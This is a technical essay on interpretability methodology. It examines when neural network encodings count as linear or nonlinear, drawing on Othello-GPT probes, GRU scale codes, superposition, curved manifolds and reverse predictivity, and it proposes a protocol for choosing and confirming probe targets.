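A target can pass all the statistical checks and still be unrelated to what the network computes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how often this happens with features from sparse autoencoders. It used 60% of the data to train the autoencoders, 20% to find the token most strongly associated with each feature, and 20% to test whether removing the feature particularly harmed predictions of that token.

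The association test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. But removing the strongly associated features that passed supported the interpretation for only 45% of them. The figure was 0.5% for control features with similar activity levels, so the associations were informative. Some of the unsupported interpretations may still be correct, since a network can compensate for a missing feature.

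A target search should end with a similar test on data not used to choose the target. The researcher should also set the strength of the edit beforehand or tune it on separate examples. An intervention fitted to the desired output is weak confirmation, as with flexible alignment maps.

### The search over fifteen number bases

Levy and Geva compared bases 2 to 14, 1000 and 2000, and base 10 performed far better than the others. The two models' representations have 4,096 dimensions and the probes were trained on 1,800 numbers, so a probe for any base could probably have fitted its training labels exactly, even if they were random. Only accuracy on the 200 held-out numbers could therefore distinguish between the bases.

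Selection noise is negligible here. If all 15 bases had a true accuracy of 20%, the best should score about 25% on 200 numbers, far below base 10's scores of over 90%. Levy and Geva also averaged over layers instead of choosing the best one. At the best layer, the base-10 probes for Mistral got every held-out number right. The candidates are about as inflexible as targets can be, because each contains the same information and picking one of 15 takes 3.9 bits.

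The other bases are their natural control. A random-network control would also help, especially for Mistral, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens. A random network might pass those tokens along and so favour base 10 as well.

The follow-up tests were independent of the search. The digit edits usually missed their exact target, but Levy and Geva had not tuned the edit strength to produce the right number. The number-word test is more open to selection bias. Its score of 68.6% is 35 of 51 words at the best layer, and choosing the layer by that same score probably inflates it by several points.

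### The search over orbital variables

Liu and colleagues took their force and ellipse variables from physics. These textbook formulas long predate the networks, so nobody fitted them to the activations.

Comparing networks is also a partial control. The ranking of the force and ellipse variables reversed between the networks with short and long contexts. If the variables were so flexible that any network would appear to encode them, these networks should have scored alike.

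Liu and colleagues probed the inputs and outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks, before and after adding them to the residual stream, and the hidden units inside the blocks. They reported the highest R² for each variable. A fair baseline would be the highest R² for each variable from the same search in untrained networks. To confirm the results, researchers would fix one location for each variable and test it on new orbits and newly trained networks.

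The evidence so far comes from probes alone, but the Newtonian account makes a precise prediction for an intervention. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + force × Δt²,

with the force measured per unit of mass. The data use Δt = 0.2, so Δt² is 0.04. If a researcher edits the activations of the short-context network until the probe's reading of the horizontal force rises by 0.5, the predicted horizontal position should move by about 0.02. A shift of that size in the right direction, across many orbits, would be much stronger evidence than another decimal place of R².

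### A short protocol

1. Write each candidate target as a formula or program that uses only the world state, never the activations or the network's output. Check that the original labels can be recovered from it with a few named variables.
2. Divide the data by whole games or episodes into a search set and a confirmation set. Set aside at least one network trained from a different seed.
3. Search freely on the search set, but record every target, layer and probe setting, including the failures.
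4. Run the same search on randomized networks and on labels shuffled between games at the same point in the sequence. Compare the best scores, and compare the winner with its input floor.
5. Choose one target, layer and type of probe. Train a new probe on the search games for each network, including the one set aside, and test it once on the confirmation games.
6. Make an edit for which the chosen target and its closest rival predict different outputs, with the strength fixed beforehand.
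7. Report the number of candidates and all their scores along with the winner's.

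## Encodings that stay nonlinear under every target tried

A search for better targets can also end without finding one. In that case the code itself may be nonlinear, but a list of failed probes is not enough to show it. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The information is present. Some decoder recovers the variable on new data.
2. The network uses it. Editing the code changes the output as the interpretation predicts.
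3. No target in a class declared beforehand is linearly readable. A simple rule must convert each target in the class back to the original variable.

An encoding is nonlinear only relative to the declared set of target variables, because some target is always linear. For example, Othello-GPT's encoding of the board counts as nonlinear if the set includes only the colour of each piece, but not if it also includes whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is.

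### Three hypotheses about a copying network

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known candidate in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs (gated recurrent units), which read one token at a time and keep everything they need in a single vector, the state. Each network read up to 9 random tokens from a set of 30 symbols and then had to repeat them, receiving each token it produced as its next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated nearly all.

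The state after the last input token must hold the whole sequence. The team tested three hypotheses about how it does this. The first was that each position has its own subspace, a separate set of directions. To test it, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to a position. They then copied some positions' dimensions from one run into another and checked whether the network produced exactly the intended mixture.

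The second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. Pairs are useful for repeating a sequence, because the network can look up the token it has just produced and output the one that followed it.

The third was that all positions share the same directions but use different scales. To replace the token at position j, the team computed

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old).

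Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two symbols, s_j is a learned scale for the position, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. The main part of s_j changes exponentially with j.

| Share of edits that worked | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
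| A scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Changing the target from tokens to pairs made edits work in the 256-unit networks and made about half of them work at 128 units. The pair test was easier, since it replaced one token at a time while the single-token test replaced about half the positions at once. But if errors at different positions were independent, the single-token score of 0.18 would mean that single replacements worked at most about 55% of the time, so the easier test couldn't explain the whole rise to 0.97.

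At 48 and 64 units, only the scale edits worked. The subspace method can succeed in networks this small. When the team trained 64-unit networks that received no feedback while repeating, pair edits worked 95% of the time. Scale edits also work in the largest networks, which have separate subspaces, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses a scale code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a learned scale for each unit can imitate the larger networks' gates.

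They also trained probes to read the final state.

| Probe | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% |
| Nonlinear | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% |
| Subtracts one token at a time | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

These scores must be for complete sequences, since guessing would get 3.3% of individual tokens right. The last probe identifies the most prominent token, subtracts its scaled vector and repeats. An ordinary nonlinear probe misses almost everything in the smallest networks, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that the information was absent.

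### How closing gates create the scales

A GRU updates its state by

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t,

where u_t is new content and z_t holds a gate between 0 and 1 for each unit. In a 1,024-unit network, individual gates shut abruptly at different times, so different units preserve different tokens. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together.

Suppose that the new content mostly reflects the current token. Token j then enters the final state with weight

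z_j(1 − z_{j+1})…(1 − z_L),

where L is the length of the sequence. With gates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three tokens get weights of about 0.38, 0.27 and 0.10. If every gate were 0.5, the order would be reversed, with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The closing gates are what make the first token the largest.

When the network starts repeating, the first token dominates the state, so the output layer outputs it. The network then receives this token as input and removes its contribution, which leaves the second token dominant. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The combined scale of all later tokens is therefore less than 0.67 times the current token's, so they can't outweigh it. All five toy models they trained repeated sequences perfectly.

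This procedure depends on feedback. New GRU decoders trained on the 64-unit networks' states recovered 98% of sequences when they received their own outputs as input, but only 25% when they didn't. When the original 64-unit networks were trained without feedback, they learned a different code, and a linear probe could recover 89% of sequences from it.

### Three digits in one number

A single number shows why the order matters. Let

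h = x₁ + x₂/10 + x₃/100,

where each x is a digit from 0 to 9. The digits 3, 7 and 2 give h = 3.72.

A ten-class linear probe gets the first digit right every time because it needs only nine cut-offs, at 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The second digit is 7 in ten separate stretches, such as 0.70 to 0.79 and 1.70 to 1.79. A linear probe with one input can give each class only one stretch, so its best possible accuracy is 19% for the second digit and 10.9% for the third, compared with 10% for guessing.

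A decoder that reads the digits in order avoids this problem. Given 3.72, it reads 3, subtracts it and multiplies by ten to get 7.2. It then reads 7, subtracts it and multiplies by ten again to get 2.

Lee and Kondor derived polynomial probes, and the degree a probe needs is one measure of how far such a code is from linear. Colour in Othello needs only degree 2. As h rises from 0 to 9.99, the answer to "is the second digit at least 5?" changes 19 times, so a polynomial needs at least degree 19 to get it right everywhere. The same question about the third digit needs at least degree 199.

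Even so, this example becomes linear if the target is either the whole number, which is h itself, or a separate class for each combination of digits. The second target works because, for any finite set of distinct points, a linear probe can give each point a the score a·h − |a|²/2, which is highest for the point nearest to h.

Neither change helps much with the GRUs. Their 30 symbols have no natural order, so a counterpart to "the whole number" would need vectors fitted to the activations, which the third condition is meant to exclude. Giving every nine-token sequence its own class would require 30⁹ classes, about 20 trillion. The declared class of targets must therefore limit how many values a target can take as well as how researchers choose them.

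### Is a sum of token vectors nonlinear?

The scale edit treats the state as a sum with one vector for each token:

h ≈ b + s₁ ⊙ e(i₁) + … + s_L ⊙ e(i_L),

where i_j is the symbol at position j. There are 270 possible combinations of position and symbol. If each has an indicator that is 1 when the combination occurs and 0 otherwise, the state is a weighted sum of the indicators. In the terms that Garg and colleagues use, the activations linearly represent the indicators without making them linearly accessible.

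Part of the difficulty is that the activations have too few dimensions. At each position exactly one of the 30 indicators is 1, so in nine-token sequences the 270 indicators vary in 9 × 29 = 261 independent directions. Weighted sums of 48 activations can reproduce at most 48 of these directions, or 18% of the variance.

But a classifier succeeds if the correct symbol scores highest, even without an exact reconstruction. The 64-unit networks trained without feedback could reproduce at most 25% of the variance, yet linear probes decoded most of their sequences. So a lack of dimensions alone doesn't make a linear probe fail. The scales also make decoding harder, because the large contributions of early tokens obscure the small ones of later tokens.

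Csordás and colleagues call the code nonlinear because every direction in the state mixes several positions. They present it as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues list it as one in their survey.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) instead regard such encodings, including the code of Csordás and colleagues, as linear in several dimensions. They describe the states as tensor product representations, the structure that Lee and colleagues used for their Othello probes. In this structure, each symbol and each position has a vector, and the network's state is a linear function of the products of symbol and position vectors, summed over the tokens.

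To test this, they trained networks with 256 units to copy or reverse six tokens from a set of 20. They fitted a sum of this kind to each network's final state and gave it to the decoder in place of the real state. The GRU and LSTM decoders still produced the right sequence at least 99.9% of the time. Linear probes on the real states did much worse at some positions.

| Linear probe accuracy (%) at position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
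|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

The tokens that are hardest to read are mostly those the decoder produces last, as expected from a scale code. These networks have 256 units for only 120 combinations of position and symbol, so they don't lack dimensions. Poor probe training is also an unlikely cause, because a probe calculated directly from the fitted sum got only 57.3% for the first token in the reversing GRU. The fitted sum misses about 7% of the variance in that network's state, which may be enough to hide the smallest contributions.

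*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a linear procedure recovers every symbol exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent. A pure scale code fails this condition because its position vectors are all multiples of one another, with scales such as 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so no weighting can keep one position and cancel the rest.

If the test is whether a target can be read out linearly, the encodings in the 48-unit and 64-unit GRUs qualify as nonlinear. The information is present, the edits show that the networks use it, and neither declared target was linearly accessible. But there were only two declared targets, and a third, numbering positions from the end of the sequence, would be easy to try.

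### When the direction changes too

A later experiment suggests that scale codes and separate subspaces are two ends of a range. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a 128-unit LSTM trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes, or speech sounds.

Each phoneme changed the state less when it came later in the word, as in a scale code, but the direction of the change also turned. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

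The team replaced one phoneme at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the network produced the whole intended word.

| Edit | Result is a made-up word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 10% |
| One subspace per two neighbouring positions | 17% | 23% |
| Scale only | 63% | 90% |
| Scale and rotation | 72% | 93% |

The version with rotation has fewer adjustable parameters than the scale-only version, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage. Most of the gain comes from the fourth position onwards, where the scales have become too similar to tell positions apart.

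If the rotation between neighbouring positions reached 90° and each turn led into new dimensions, every position would have its own subspace and a linear probe could read the phonemes. Momeni and colleagues have studied only one network size so far, and they propose testing whether the angle grows with size.

### Features packed too densely

Crowding can prevent a linear probe from reading features accurately even when each has a fixed direction and no position is involved. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in one dimension. For example, let a and b each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the only activation be h = a − b. ReLU(h) recovers a and ReLU(−h) recovers b, except when both are 1. With p = 0.01, each ReLU readout has an R² of about 0.99. A linear probe gets only 0.5 for either feature,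 however rare the features are.

This example also becomes perfectly linear when the target is a − b, which determines both features unless they occur together. With thousands of features, no replacement target is as obvious.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear from nonlinear superposition by whether a linear decoder can reach a chosen R². Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe barely increases the number of features it can read. Their result is consistent with the ReLU example because they require the probe to work for every combination of up to k active features, while an average R² can be high even if the decoder fails on combinations that almost never occur.

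Those rare combinations matter when the data change. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on data where concept 1 appeared with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, then tested them on concepts 1 and 3 together. A linear probe that was perfect on the training combinations could fail on the new one, so the same code may look linear or nonlinear depending on which combinations a researcher samples.

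The evidence from language models is weaker. On Pythia-70M, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used directions learned without labels and searched for a small set of active features separately for each input. Classifiers trained on these features beat classifiers trained on the raw activations, which suggests that some information was hard to read linearly. On Gemma-2-2B, the method beat sparse autoencoders on all eight datasets, but that comparison doesn't show that linear probes on the activations missed anything. Both experiments used a benchmark's class labels as targets, so different target variables might still have been linearly readable.

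### Curved manifolds in language models

Activations can also follow a curve as a variable changes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The model's predictions gradually came to match the distribution. When the researchers raised the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve.

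A linear probe was trained to choose among nine values of the mean, spaced 50 apart. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. A linear probe can therefore read a curved encoding when the target is a set of classes, much as it can read a circle of weekdays when the targets are the cosine and sine of the day's angle. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values, so no single direction separates values across the whole range.

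The curve mattered more for editing. To change the mean from 300 to 500, the team moved the activations halfway along a straight line towards those for 700. The model's predictions then had the right mean but far too wide a spread. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar difference in a model that tracked positions on a grid. Moving along a fitted surface controlled the two coordinates separately, while straight-line edits made the model's output jump between positions.

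Kutluozen and colleagues measure curvature by reversing the usual linear probe and predicting the activations from the variables. In two versions of a small trained network, a linear probe recovered both input variables perfectly. Predicting the activations from those variables gave an R² of 0.99 for the version trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the version trained without it. The second version's activations had more structure that was not linear in the variables, and the usual probe didn't detect it.

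### State tracking that only looks nonlinear

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to read a sequence of operations, such as reorderings of four objects, and report the combined result after each one. One task had 12 possible results in three classes of four. After the first 16 steps, a transformer identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact result only 24.98% of the time. Linear probes on its activations could also identify the class, but were near chance at distinguishing the four results within it.

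The transformer gave the four members of the class almost exactly equal probabilities, so it used no information about which was correct. This fails the second condition, though a researcher who probed only for the exact result might suspect a nonlinear code. Mamba-2, a state-space model (a newer kind of recurrent network), often behaved the same way. On each of three tasks, two of three two-layer models identified the class but not which member was correct.

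Recurrent networks passed through other groupings during training. In a task with 60 possible results, one GRU grouped them into 20 sets of three. The average states for these sets lay close to the 20 corners of a dodecahedron in a three-dimensional subspace. The corners are all equally far from the centre, so a linear probe with 20 classes should be able to separate them. When Zhang and Li copied this subspace from one run into another and gave both runs the same further inputs, the receiving network continued from the copied set, so the right target was the set, which is coarser than the 60 results the task suggested.

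### Are these codes limited to small or recurrent networks?

The strongest evidence for codes that stay nonlinear comes from recurrent networks with at most 256 units. The code depends on both the network's size and how it produces its output. Larger GRUs gave positions their own subspaces on the same task, and 64-unit GRUs learned a much more readable code when they received no feedback.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers and state-space models could learn scale codes too. Large language models have far more features than dimensions, so they would also benefit from compression, and the GRUs' scale codes worked even with 16-bit numbers. But these codes suit tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it has less need to compress a whole sequence into one vector.

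OLMo 2 32B may be the most interesting open case among large language models. It adds well, but sinusoidal probes did poorly on its number embeddings. Its number encoding would count as nonlinear under the test above only if a decoder could read unseen numbers from those embeddings and an edit changed the model's sums as predicted.

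## What the switch from nonlinear to linear shows

Researchers agree that linear probes read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly with relative labels and poorly with absolute ones, but they disagree about what this shows. Some see support for the linear representation hypothesis, while others caution that "linear" describes the researcher's variables as much as the network. Work from 2026 adds that a successful linear probe may reveal little about how activations are arranged, and that "linear or not" may be too crude a question.

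### A prediction made in advance

The case for the hypothesis rests partly on a prediction made before the result was known. Before anyone tried relative labels, the evidence pointed towards a nonlinear code. Yet, by Nanda's account, Chris Olah had pre-registered a prediction that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg expected it to be truly nonlinear. When the model turned out to represent ownership linearly, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis "has real predictive power".

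Nanda heard about the prediction second-hand and doesn't give its wording. As he reports it, Olah did not name ownership or any other variable. Olah's prediction could therefore have survived even if ownership labels had also failed to reveal a linear code, because someone who expects one can always keep looking for the right labels. Wattenberg's prediction was riskier, in the sense that it could more easily turn out wrong, because one good relabelling was enough to refute it.

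The result is a weak test of the general hypothesis because the target could be chosen afterwards, and every network encodes some target linearly. It is still strong evidence about Othello-GPT. Ownership is only colour multiplied by turn, about the simplest relabelling the game offers, and there would be no reason for this change to raise accuracy by 25 points if the encoding were truly nonlinear.

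Chawla and colleagues removed this freedom by applying the relative labels from earlier work to new variants of Othello, and the linear probes succeeded again. This was a fairer test, but it tested a narrower claim. If the probes had failed, researchers would have doubted that ownership matters in those games before they doubted that networks encode information as directions.

Wattenberg's later writing is more favourable to linear codes. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors, and write that a growing body of evidence supports it.

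### From one network to all networks

Smith (2024) distinguishes the strong and weak forms of the hypothesis in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith considers the weak form well supported but argues that finding many linear examples provides little support for the strong form.

The linear Othello board is decent evidence that linear codes are common, but almost no evidence that they are universal. We can show this with a rough calculation that treats the board as a random draw from all the variables that networks encode. If the strong form is true, the board is certain to be linear. If 80% of variables are linear, the chance is 80%. A linear board therefore favours the strong form over the 80% theory by only 1.25 to 1, but over a theory on which 20% of variables are linear by 5 to 1. A single counterexample, such as the scale codes in small recurrent networks, is enough to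 refute the strong form.

Othello-GPT isn't a representative network, either. Nanda points out that it probably has more parameters than its task needs, while language models always have too few. By his count, the board takes up only a quarter of Othello-GPT's dimensions. A network that large has room for separate directions, whereas the GRUs did not use them when they had too few units. Nanda calls the result "moderate evidence" for linear representations.

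*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Smith has since written that the essay's title should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

One of Smith's arguments implies that a chess program can follow the rule for moving a knight without a variable that stands for the rule. Othello-GPT likewise has to apply the rule about enclosing discs, but it could do so through hundreds of neurons that each detect one pattern on one line. Being able to read the board from directions in its activations doesn't show that the rest of its computation uses directions too.

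Olah still counts the Othello result as support for linearity, which he defines by addition and scaling. He argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that probing and adding vectors both test it. Probe accuracy tests neither property, but the edits do support addition, since researchers could change several squares at once by adding their directions. The edits hardly test scaling, because a disc is either mine or not and has no intensity.

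Lee and colleagues complain in their survey that researchers often treat a readable feature as one the network uses. This confusion matters more as the hypothesis spreads. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using its name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

In Othello, whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the error tolerance. If we allow 1% of squares to be wrong, ownership counts as linear but colour doesn't. If we allow 30%, both do. But the 30% tolerance is too loose, because the linear input floor in *How High Is 0.6?* meets it without using the network.

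### Squared distance and the natural variable

The paper that reported the linear code also contains the best-known argument that linearity depends on the observer. Wattenberg contributed it. Imagine a network with a perfect model of the physical world, and suppose that one neuron's activity equals the square of the distance between two objects when the network computes the gravity between them. A researcher who probes for distance r will call the code nonlinear, because r is the square root of the activity. Newton's law is

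F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

so a researcher who starts from the law may probe for r² and call the same code linear. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

One reply is that the network's later layers determine which variable the network uses. Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. If the next layer uses r² directly, squared distance is the network's variable. If the next layer takes the square root first, distance is the better candidate.

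This requires looking at the later layers and not just at the formula. The force is proportional to 1/r², so it isn't linear in r² either. Taking logarithms gives

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r,

which turns the law into a sum that a single layer could compute from log r. Three networks could all predict the force correctly while storing r², 1/r² and log r.

A network can also use the same quantity in ways that favor different variables. Suppose the same network predicts how long a ship takes to travel between the two objects at a known speed. That time depends on r. If both calculations read the same neuron, the gravity calculation might use its value directly, while the travel calculation takes the square root to get r. Neither r nor r² would then be the natural variable for the whole network.

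Othello-GPT's use of the board is easier to interpret because the network has only one task. Legal moves depend on ownership alone, and the neuron that led Nanda to the relative labels responds to the same ownership pattern on both players' turns. If training had also required the network to name the winner as Black or White, some later layer would have needed information about colour.

The attention heads that follow only one player's moves provide evidence from earlier in the computation. In the first layer, Nanda and colleagues found two that follow the moves of the player about to play and three that follow the opponent's. Researchers can see this pattern without labelling any squares, so it doesn't depend on their choice of target.

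However, the heads show only how the network gathers information about ownership, not how it uses the result. They sort moves by who made them, but later flips can change who owns a disc. A network could also sort moves this way and then multiply by turn to get colour. That is less likely because linear probes for colour score poorly, and edits along fixed ownership directions work on both players' positions.

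There is also a practical reason to prefer ownership. The residual stream x is a sum of the outputs of the network's components, x₁ + x₂ + …, so any linear readout splits in the same way:

w·x = w·x₁ + w·x₂ + …

A researcher can therefore measure how much each attention head or neuron contributes to the reading "D4 is mine". Colour is a product of two such sums, so it can't be divided among components in the same way. Nanda and colleagues used this property to explain how the network identifies empty squares. They calculated the vector that first-layer heads write when someone plays on a square and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so the two point in nearly opposite directions, as expected if the heads are recording that the square is no longer empty.

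### What a readable direction leaves out

A linear probe uses only the components of the activations along a few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that this makes it weak evidence about geometry, since about 100 random hidden units were enough for near-perfect readings in their simulation.

Their reverse test predicts the activations from the variables instead. Let f be the activations and z the variables of interest. After fitting the best weights W and constant μ for predicting f from z, they compute the reverse predictivity:

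R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

The score is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of z explains. If z linearly explains variance V and everything else adds variance U, the score is V/(V + U). An ordinary probe can recover z perfectly even when U is much larger than V, as long as the other variation doesn't interfere with its readings.

With 1,024 hidden units, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for a random network and 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on large weights. The two input variables covered a square, which the trained network represented as a flat sheet and the random network as a saddle. An ordinary probe recovers the same square from both because it ignores the direction in which the saddle bends.

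Pretrained vision models fall in between. Kutluozen and colleagues made drawings of people and animals and tried to read 12 position coordinates from DINOv3. The ordinary R² was 0.88 for DINOv3 and at most 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights. The reverse scores were 0.18 and 0.02. The reverse score has a ceiling because 12 variables can't explain more variance than the 12 directions along which the activations vary most. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and the random network reached 5% of its own.

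Variables that could be read more accurately from a model's activations didn't always explain a larger share of the activations' variance. The largest of three DINOv3 models had a higher ordinary R² than the smallest (0.914 versus 0.855) but a lower reverse score (0.169 versus 0.257). On two standard image benchmarks, pretrained models had higher ordinary scores than random networks but lower reverse scores, partly because the random networks' activations varied along very few directions.

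Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a low reverse score rules out only a linear arrangement of the chosen variables. A network can encode a variable faithfully along a curve and still score badly. In the weekday circle, for example, if the activations are the cosine and sine of the day's angle, predicting them from the day's number, 0 to 6, gives a reverse score of only 0.33, while predicting them from the cosine and sine gives 1. Reverse predictivity therefore depends on the choice of target, just as ordinary probing does.

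No one appears to have run this test on Othello-GPT, and Kutluozen and colleagues mention board-state probes only as future work. The nearest result comes from Singh and colleagues, who deleted each square's probe directions and found no second linear copy. That result does not show how much of the variance those directions carried. A useful test would compare ownership with colour while also supplying whose turn it is and which squares are empty. If the network stores ownership, replacing it with colour should lower the score sharply, because the two are almost uncorrelated.

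The Othello edits do provide some evidence about geometry. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the weights that read a feature and the vector that changes it are different mathematical objects, although researchers often treat them as the same. Suppose the activations are m·(1, 0) + q·(1, 1), where q is some other feature. The weights (1, −1) recover m exactly, but adding (1, −1) to the activations raises m by 2 and lowers q by 1. A linear probe can therefore be accurate even if adding its weights to the activations disturbs other features. Nanda and colleagues added their probe's weights to the activations and got almost exactly the right moves, so any such disturbance must have been small, or at least harmless to the network's choice of moves.

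### Degrees instead of a yes or no

Lee and Kondor's polynomial probes offer a way to avoid choosing between "linear" and "nonlinear". They are based on a symmetry between models with identical outputs. An invertible affine map relates the models' final activations if those activations span every dimension and the output weights have full rank. A family of probes must stay the same as a whole under such maps, and it must also be a finite-dimensional vector space, which keeps the probes simple.

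An experiment by Lee and Kondor shows that a probe can fail after a change of coordinates when its family lacks this symmetry. They fitted a full degree-2 probe and another that used only 50 products of individual activations, then changed the coordinates. They could convert the full probe exactly, with errors of about 10⁻¹¹. The restricted probe's R² fell to −18.3 when it was limited to the same 50 products in the new coordinates.

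They also tested the pattern behind the Othello result by placing two variables, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and using probes to predict whether the two were equal. Linear probes scored 50.1% and degree-2 probes 100%. Equality depends on the product of the two variables, just as colour depends on the product of turn and ownership. So if linear probes read turn and ownership accurately, colour has degree 2 in Othello-GPT and ownership has degree 1. Giving each variable its own degree describes both groups' findings without calling the whole board linear or nonlinear.

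The argument is limited because Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final activations and say that middle layers may have different symmetries, whereas Othello-GPT's board is easiest to read slightly before the final layer. Symmetry alone also doesn't exclude two-layer ReLU probes, because a first layer with adjustable weights and constants can absorb any change of coordinates the symmetry allows. These probes fail the other requirement, that they form a vector space, because adding two of them generally takes more hidden units. Without that requirement, the argument gives no reason to prefer polynomials to these probes.

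### Where the accounts conflict

Reverse predictivity depends on the scale of each activation, but degree does not. Suppose the activations are (z, e), where z is the variable of interest, e is unrelated to it, and both have variance 1. The reverse predictivity of z is 0.5. Multiplying the first activation by 3 raises it to 0.9, while multiplying the second by 3 instead lowers it to 0.1. In all three cases, a linear probe reads z perfectly and z has degree 1.

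Yao and colleagues classify measures by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Measures based on how variance is distributed generally stay the same under rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling, but change when a single direction is stretched. A researcher who regards stretched activations as the same representation should therefore ignore reverse predictivity. Others can use it to study how one trained network arranges its activations, but Yao and colleagues would want the result to hold across training runs before anyone generalizes from it.

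The paper's argument about squared distance conflicts with its claim of predictive power. If linearity depends on the description, the hypothesis predicts only that some reasonable description will make the encoding look linear. It needs a standard for "reasonable" that doesn't depend on the probe's score. The best candidate is whether later layers use that description, which an intervention can test.

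| Disagreement | Observation that bears on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Are linear codes the rule? | How often linear probes succeed with labels fixed in advance, especially in crowded networks | Ownership held up in new Othello variants, but small GRUs use scale codes |
| Is ownership the network's own variable or just a convenient description? | An edit for which ownership and colour predict different moves | The same ownership directions work on both players' turns; no direct test appears to exist |
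| Does the board account for most of the activations' variance? | Reverse predictivity, compared with its ceiling and with random networks | Apparently none for Othello-GPT |
| Does the nonlinear colour probe just multiply ownership by turn? | The accuracy of a probe limited to that one product | Two ReLU units could do it; no one appears to have examined the trained probe |

The answers can differ. For example, ownership could account for a tenth of the variance in Othello-GPT's activations and still determine nearly every move it predicts.
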